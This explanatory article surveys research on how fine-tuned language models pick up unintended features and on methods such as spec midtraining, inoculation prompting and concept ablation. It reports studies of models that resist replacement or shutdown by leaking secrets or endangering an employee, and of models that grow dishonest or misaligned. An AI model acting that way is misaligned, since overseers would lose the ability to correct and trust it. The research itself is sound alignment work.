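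The researchers then looked for the same effect in released models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions with fixed templates. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of 85% of texts correctly with familiar templates and 48% with the others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%.

This part of the study is weaker. The researchers could not see which templates a model had learned to associate with a task, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. Any model that is less accurate with some templates than others would show a drop under this method. They also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2.

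### Narrow fine-tuning and mixed training data

Many of the most striking results in earlier sections come from models that researchers fine-tuned on one kind of data. *Narrow finetuning is different*, an essay on AI safety research methods, argues that such models may be poor guides to commercial ones, because a broader mix of data would rule out some of the strange behavior that narrow data allow. Narrow training can also make one concept active everywhere. One of the essay's writers implanted false facts in models, which then brought up those facts in barely related conversations. The facts became less prominent when the training data included generic text. The essay also suggests that narrowly trained behavior may carry over less well to new contexts.

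*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides good evidence for the point about prominence. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent that had to guess what the models had learned could no longer reliably identify even the subject. In one model, however, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the researchers wanted to study.

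Mixing does not solve the whole problem. Tülu 3 saw its 250 invention questions among hundreds of thousands of examples on other subjects and still learned the wrong rule. Unrelated data help only if they happen to contain the missing combination, and few people think to write questions about real inventions for a training set. However, the error mostly stayed close to its source. Tülu 3 wrongly rejected questions of a certain form but did not take on a new character, whereas models trained only on insecure code can. The objection therefore applies more to how far a trait spreads than to whether a model picks up an unintended feature.

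A model can also learn a broad trait that appears in only a small part of its training data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, altered 5% of the fine-tuning and preference data for Llama 3.1 8B to show traits such as overconfidence, and the model then showed those traits on other prompts. This is limited evidence, since the altered examples displayed the traits openly. A more worrying result is that, according to Ye and colleagues, a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest after release. Anthropic left the dataset out when it trained Opus 4.8.

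Many of Ye and colleagues' datasets look less artificial than insecure code or lists of old bird names, which partly answers the objection. Most of the datasets (72%) also produced their target behavior in all five other models tested. But each dataset had only about 150 examples and was the only fine-tuning data used, so the results may not carry over to commercial training.

The objection also matters less for companies that fine-tune models on their own narrow data, because the experiments resemble what they do. One commenter on the essay argued that all training after pretraining is narrow, and that released models show the same problems. Someone accepted this in reply but pointed out that researchers' datasets are narrower still. Researchers can test how much this difference of degree matters by adding their data to a broad mix and checking whether the effect remains.

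### What can be learned without the training data

Outsiders can show that a released model behaves oddly, and they can often find which changes to a prompt matter. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 about 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?". The researchers could find no simple rule that separates the wordings that got a no from those that didn't. The model also wrongly rejected most other small sums, except when the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other.

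These tests cannot show why Haiku learned to do this. The cause could be too many examples of correcting false claims, as with Tülu 3, or a reward for catching mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the model's training data only as a "proprietary mix" of web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, which is far too little detail for a tool like TURF. There are also many behaviors to explain. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behavior in leading models.

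An outsider could have noticed ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, but only OpenAI could check whether its training had rewarded them. Its usage data showed that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, making mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as under other settings. Its training records showed that the reward for this personality favored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Some of the model's own answers had also become training data for later models, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 used these words even more, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI did not report retraining a model with only the reward changed, so its evidence for the cause is less direct than that from the invention experiment.

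People can miss these problems even when they have the training data. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of their datasets to machine learning researchers, who chose which of eight behaviors each would produce. Most datasets produced several, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Because 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, always choosing that behavior would also have been right more often than the researchers were.

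Automated comparison of preferred and rejected responses can find some unintended features before training. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts more common in the preferred responses than the rejected ones in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They found signals that favored sycophancy and weaker safeguards, and a model trained on the data became easier to jailbreak than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

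## Choosing the feature on purpose

Developers who know that two features fit their training data can add examples in which the features disagree, but these can be hard to write or collect. Other methods keep the training answers and change something else, such as the text given to the model beforehand, the prompts, the training loss or the model's activations. These methods also work as experiments, because if two models learn from the same answers and generalize differently, whatever the researchers changed must have caused the difference.

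### Explaining the answers before training on them

Some AI companies write a specification, or spec, that describes how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Developers usually teach a spec through example conversations, but those conversations may fit several principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a midtraining stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning on the conversations, in which the model reads synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons behind it.

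In the researchers' simplest experiment, the fine-tuning data contained cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These were consistent with a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or no preference beyond cheese. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by support for America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data.

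Both models generalized to subjects that did not appear in the cheese data. The affordability model preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transportation and fashion, and the pro-America model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The 6,400 pro-America documents that accompany *Model Spec Midtraining* include product reviews, a podcast transcript and internal test reports. They state the value openly but apply it to cheese. The documents alone might have taught the models these values, so Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents followed by ordinary instruction training without the cheese data. These models showed the values less on new subjects. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes another control, in which having the value and the behavior occur together in the training data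 was not enough, and the documents had to present the behavior as a consequence of the value.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents change the prior odds between affordability and patriotism, and the cheese data leave those odds unchanged. It is less obvious why fine-tuning on cheese would strengthen a value on other subjects. One possible reason is that the documents describe an assistant called Llama, and the cheese answers are evidence that the model should behave like that assistant.

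The result is consistent with the experiment on trading-ship crews, where models followed the motive they had read about until 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted it. Midtraining may therefore be better at settling ambiguous cases than at protecting a value from data that contradict it.

### From cheese to agents

Li and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful behavior in agents. In their test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations without tools, so the test differed greatly from training.

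Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the average rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither came close to that result on its own. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, a method based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, gave rates of 48% and 14%, respectively.

The researchers then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Models with midtraining needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same rate. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up when there were many examples. Both methods brought misalignment close to zero in that case, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

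The cheese models were trained on their documents before any chat training, but the agent models were trained on theirs after it was finished, as one of the researchers explains in the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*. A commenter there argues that a model with a concept of itself might learn from such documents only which characteristics its developers want it to display, which low rates on this test could not rule out.

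A written spec can also fit several interpretations. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five rules with a version that explained the values behind the rules and a version of similar length that added more detailed rules. Models sometimes used a rule to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule should prevent. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

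### When midtraining has less effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a mostly negative result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that face a choice and act well. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that act badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

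The documents had the expected effect on answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. In chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored about the same. In agent tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. On some tests, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

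This doesn't necessarily contradict the cheese experiment. OpenAI's documents told stories about other AIs instead of explaining the model's own behavior, and no later examples demonstrated the values in the stories, so the documents had no ambiguous examples to clarify. But OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, and according to The Decoder, Li and colleagues have not tested their method under it. The benefits of explaining a spec might shrink under reinforcement learning too.

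Unequal amounts of data can also exaggerate the advantage of documents over example conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents about compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs on similar content, but the document model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other on about 0.19 million. Quantity is less likely to explain the gap for Li and colleagues' agents, because adding more conversations without written reasoning did not close it.

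Google DeepMind researchers adapted the method to a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of desirable traits, then trained the model on documents about a Gemini with these traits and on conversations that demonstrated them. They tested it in four unfamiliar settings, including agent tasks with pressure to break rules and long conversations with a simulated therapy client who had delusions.

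Training on conversations improved the results in all four settings. Midtraining improved the results in most of them and often added to the effect of conversation training, but it was hard to get right. The researchers spent weeks without a positive result, and many of their models lost general abilities. Early versions could list the traits when asked about good principles but did not reliably show them in conversation. This suggests that a model can learn a description of itself without acting on it.

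The conversations also had unintended features. To teach the model not to rush ahead with unclear requests, the researchers wrote examples in which it asked for clarification. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but none showed when a question needs no clarification. The researchers therefore built a tool that uses a language model to look for patterns that occur too often across a dataset.

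In one dataset, many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing these examples lowered the share of the model's answers that opened this way from 26% to 20%. The researchers had suspected this habit made the model more likely to accept a user's delusions, but the delusion score did not improve. Finding an unintended pattern in the data is therefore not enough to show that it causes a particular failure.

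### A stated rule as part of the training loss

A developer may be able to state the intended rule in one sentence. Gao and colleagues tried this with their ambiguous arithmetic task, in which "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example. They told the model which number to use but not what to do with it, so it still had to learn the operation from the 200 training examples. They left this hint out at test time.

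Simply placing the statement in the training prompts did not help, probably because a model can fit every example without paying attention to it. The researchers instead trained on three versions of each example and minimized

loss = L₀ + λ · (L₊ − 0.1 · L₋).

L₀ is the error on the plain example, L₊ the error when a correct statement precedes it, and L₋ the error when a misleading statement precedes it. The constant λ sets the strength of the added terms. The minus sign trains the model to get worse at giving the answer after the misleading statement. The table shows accuracy on conflict cases with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four ways of saying which number to use.

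| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.0% |
| Correct statement in the prompt | 49.7% |
| Both statements in one prompt, labeled as right and wrong | 77.3% |
| Three versions, error minimized on all of them | 75.7% |
| Full method without the misleading version | 74.8% |
| Full method without the correct version | 68.9% |
| Full method | 97.6% |

The comparison with minimizing the error on all three versions is the most informative. Only the sign of one term differs, so the opposing directions of training must matter as well as the extra text. It is less clear why the method works. The misleading rule also gives the right answer on the training examples, so the minus sign trains the model to get those examples wrong when it is given that rule. This may weaken its ability to compute the answer from the wrong number. Gao and colleagues found that the full method turned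 the training gradient toward the intended rule within one pass through the data, but they say this does not fully explain the effect.

The gains were smaller when the unintended feature was only partly correlated with the label. In a medical task, some training cases suggested a diagnosis early on, and the suggestion was right 70% of the time. When the suggestion was misleading at test time, accuracy was 37.0% after plain fine-tuning and 45.2% with the full method. Accuracy with the full method was 68.2% when there was no suggestion, so the model still relied heavily on the suggestion.

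The researchers also tested sentence pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence implies the other, the problem that earlier affected BERT. The full method raised Llama's accuracy on these pairs from 39.2% to 47.5%. Stating a rule evidently helps most when the data fit two rules equally well.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting does the opposite by requesting the unwanted behavior, but only during training. Tan and colleagues proposed this method in *Inoculation Prompting*, as did Wichers and colleagues in a separate 2025 paper.

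Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. They also fine-tuned a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary system prompts, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back.

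The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model gives a harmful training answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The error signal in cross-entropy training is the total probability the model gives to all other answers, so the instruction reduces it from 99% to 10%. The instruction does not reduce the signal for other features of the answer, such as its language, so the model can still learn those.

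Wichers and colleagues proposed choosing the instruction by how strongly it produces the behavior before training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this a good guide but says it doesn't explain all the results. If an instruction specifies everything in the training answers, the model has almost nothing left to learn, and the wanted behavior disappears along with the unwanted one.

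### How much of the benefit comes from the prompt

Any prompt that appears throughout training and is then removed can become a condition for the behavior, as happened with the fact about Venus. The small linear model shows how this effect differs from inoculation. Suppose the training answers have a wanted trait and an unwanted one, each with a target score of 1. Let A be a feature of every request and P a prompt that appears only in training, both of size 1. An irrelevant prompt starts with no influence, so gradient descent divides each score equally between A and P. A prompt that already produces the unwanted trait at 0.9 leaves only 0.1 of that trait's score to divide. The table gives the scores when the prompt is absent.

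| Prompt during training | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One irrelevant prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One request for the unwanted trait | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Thousands of wordings of that request | about 1.00 | about 0.10 |

In the last row, no single wording appears often enough to take much of the weight, so A gets nearly all of it. The meaning of the request still accounts for 0.9 of the unwanted trait.

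Riché and Warncke saw this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 to answer playfully in French. Asking for playfulness in one fixed wording suppressed both traits. When they used thousands of wordings, most of the French returned, but playfulness increased only slightly.

In most of Riché and Warncke's other experiments, varying the wording also brought back much of the unwanted trait. With insecure code, it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. The linear model gives a similar result if the request is weak. If the request alone produces only 0.3 of the unwanted trait, the trait's score is 0.35 with one fixed wording and about 0.70 with many wordings. The language model also became less misaligned when Riché and Warncke merely used one neutral system prompt in training and another in the test.

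They conclude that part of the published benefit comes from tying all behavior to the prompt, but that inoculation has a real effect of its own when it works well. How much each contributes varies greatly between experiments. They used weaker models than some other researchers have, and in their experiment with insecure code, the request to be malicious had no effect, though it had worked for Tan and colleagues.

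### Training away the trigger

If an inoculated model behaves well without the instruction, developers can use its good answers to correct how it behaves when the instruction is present. Gautam and Shah did this in 2026 with consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not certain text surrounds a question. They fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice, with an instruction that described the harmful trait. Then they collected 200 answers from each model without the instruction and trained the model to give the same answers when the instruction was put back in front of the questions.

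For models trained on dangerous sports advice, restoring the instruction had produced misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time, even though the instruction limited the harm to sports and asked for harmless behavior elsewhere. After consistency training, the rate was close to zero in all three models. Training on 200 ordinary question-and-answer pairs only partly reduced the problem, so the match between question, instruction and answer mattered.

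The repair also worked on wordings the models had not seen. In the sports experiment, paraphrases and indirect hints produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time, but for medical and financial advice, the most strongly worded request for an evil assistant still had some effect. The training data pair the instruction with good answers, which inoculation does not do. The method copies those answers from a setting where the model already behaves well, so it would not help with a flaw that appears in every setting.

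### Giving a new word a meaning in advance

Inoculating with an invented word could avoid tying behavior to ordinary language. An ordinary instruction works because the model already associates its words with the unwanted behavior. A new word has no such associations, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports an attempt to supply them first. The researchers trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, on 300 million tokens of documents about a special "quarantine" mode. In these documents, AIs behave badly only in that mode, for research purposes. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with system prompts that placed it in the mode.

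Without the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but had not read the documents. On broader tests, misalignment was 17% instead of 41%. When the risky advice was in German, the model still learned to answer in German, so it had not simply ignored the training data. The prompts alone did not reduce misalignment, which is evidence that a missing trigger does not explain the whole effect.

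But documents in which the mode made AIs talk about baking also reduced misalignment somewhat, although they never mentioned unsafe behavior. Some of the benefit must therefore come from teaching the model that a mode changes behavior at all. The best amount of text was also hard to predict. With 1.8 billion tokens of documents, the rates rose to 38% and 26%, perhaps because the model learned more about misbehaving AIs than about the condition under which they misbehave. The same recipe did not work in a smaller Nemotron model and had mixed results in a larger one. Ordinary inoculation prompting with 64 wordings reduced risky advice further and was about as good on the broader tests.

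### Removing a direction during training

Researchers can also prevent a model from using a feature while it learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They first look for directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they replace each activation h with

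h − (h · v) v,

where v is a direction of length 1. This removes the part of the activation that lies along v, so training cannot reduce the error by using it. The model runs normally afterwards.

Suppose that in the linear model the intended feature A has size 1 and the unintended feature B has size 3. Ordinary training gives B 90% of the influence. If B is missing during training, its weight stays at zero and the whole score comes from A. B then has no effect on the score, even when it is present again. But if earlier training had already given B some weight, that weight would remain.

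Removing B can also damage A if the model represents them along similar directions. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, 80% of A's length remains. At a cosine of 0.95, only 31% remains, and the model may learn to rely on some other feature instead.

Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold this way without harming performance on the training task. They also moved models toward the intended feature in multiple-choice tasks with planted confounds. Blocking a direction during training gives better evidence about causes than steering a finished model, because it tests whether the model needs that direction to learn the behavior. Bakman and colleagues used similar reasoning when they subtracted activations related to private data.

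### What the designer has to know

The methods require different knowledge before training.

| Method | Intended rule | Unintended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | needed | needed |
| Documents that explain the behavior | needed | not needed |
| Correct and misleading statements in the loss | needed | needed |
| Inoculation prompting | not needed | needed |
| Concept ablation | not needed | needed, as a direction in the model |
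| A fixed irrelevant prompt | not needed | not needed |
| Updating only the last layers | not needed | not needed |

Methods that need neither kind of knowledge cannot separate wanted from unwanted behavior. A fixed irrelevant prompt can suppress both, and training only late layers also limits useful generalization.

Someone who knows only one unintended feature can guard against only that one. Suppose the linear model has a third feature, C, of size 2, which also fits every training example. Removing B leaves A with 20% of the influence and C with 80%, because influence grows with the square of size. The model then follows C, which is also unintended, and a test that puts A and B in conflict would not reveal this.

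Explaining the intended rule can keep a model from generalizing along features that nobody has noticed. The documents about affordability did not have to rule out patriotism explicitly. This makes midtraining attractive for broad values, where developers can't list every alternative. But it requires far more text than an instruction does, and developers have to understand the rule well enough to explain it. For a narrow problem they can already name, such as a habit of flattering users, inoculation takes much less work to try, and they can test the model afterwards with the instruction restored.
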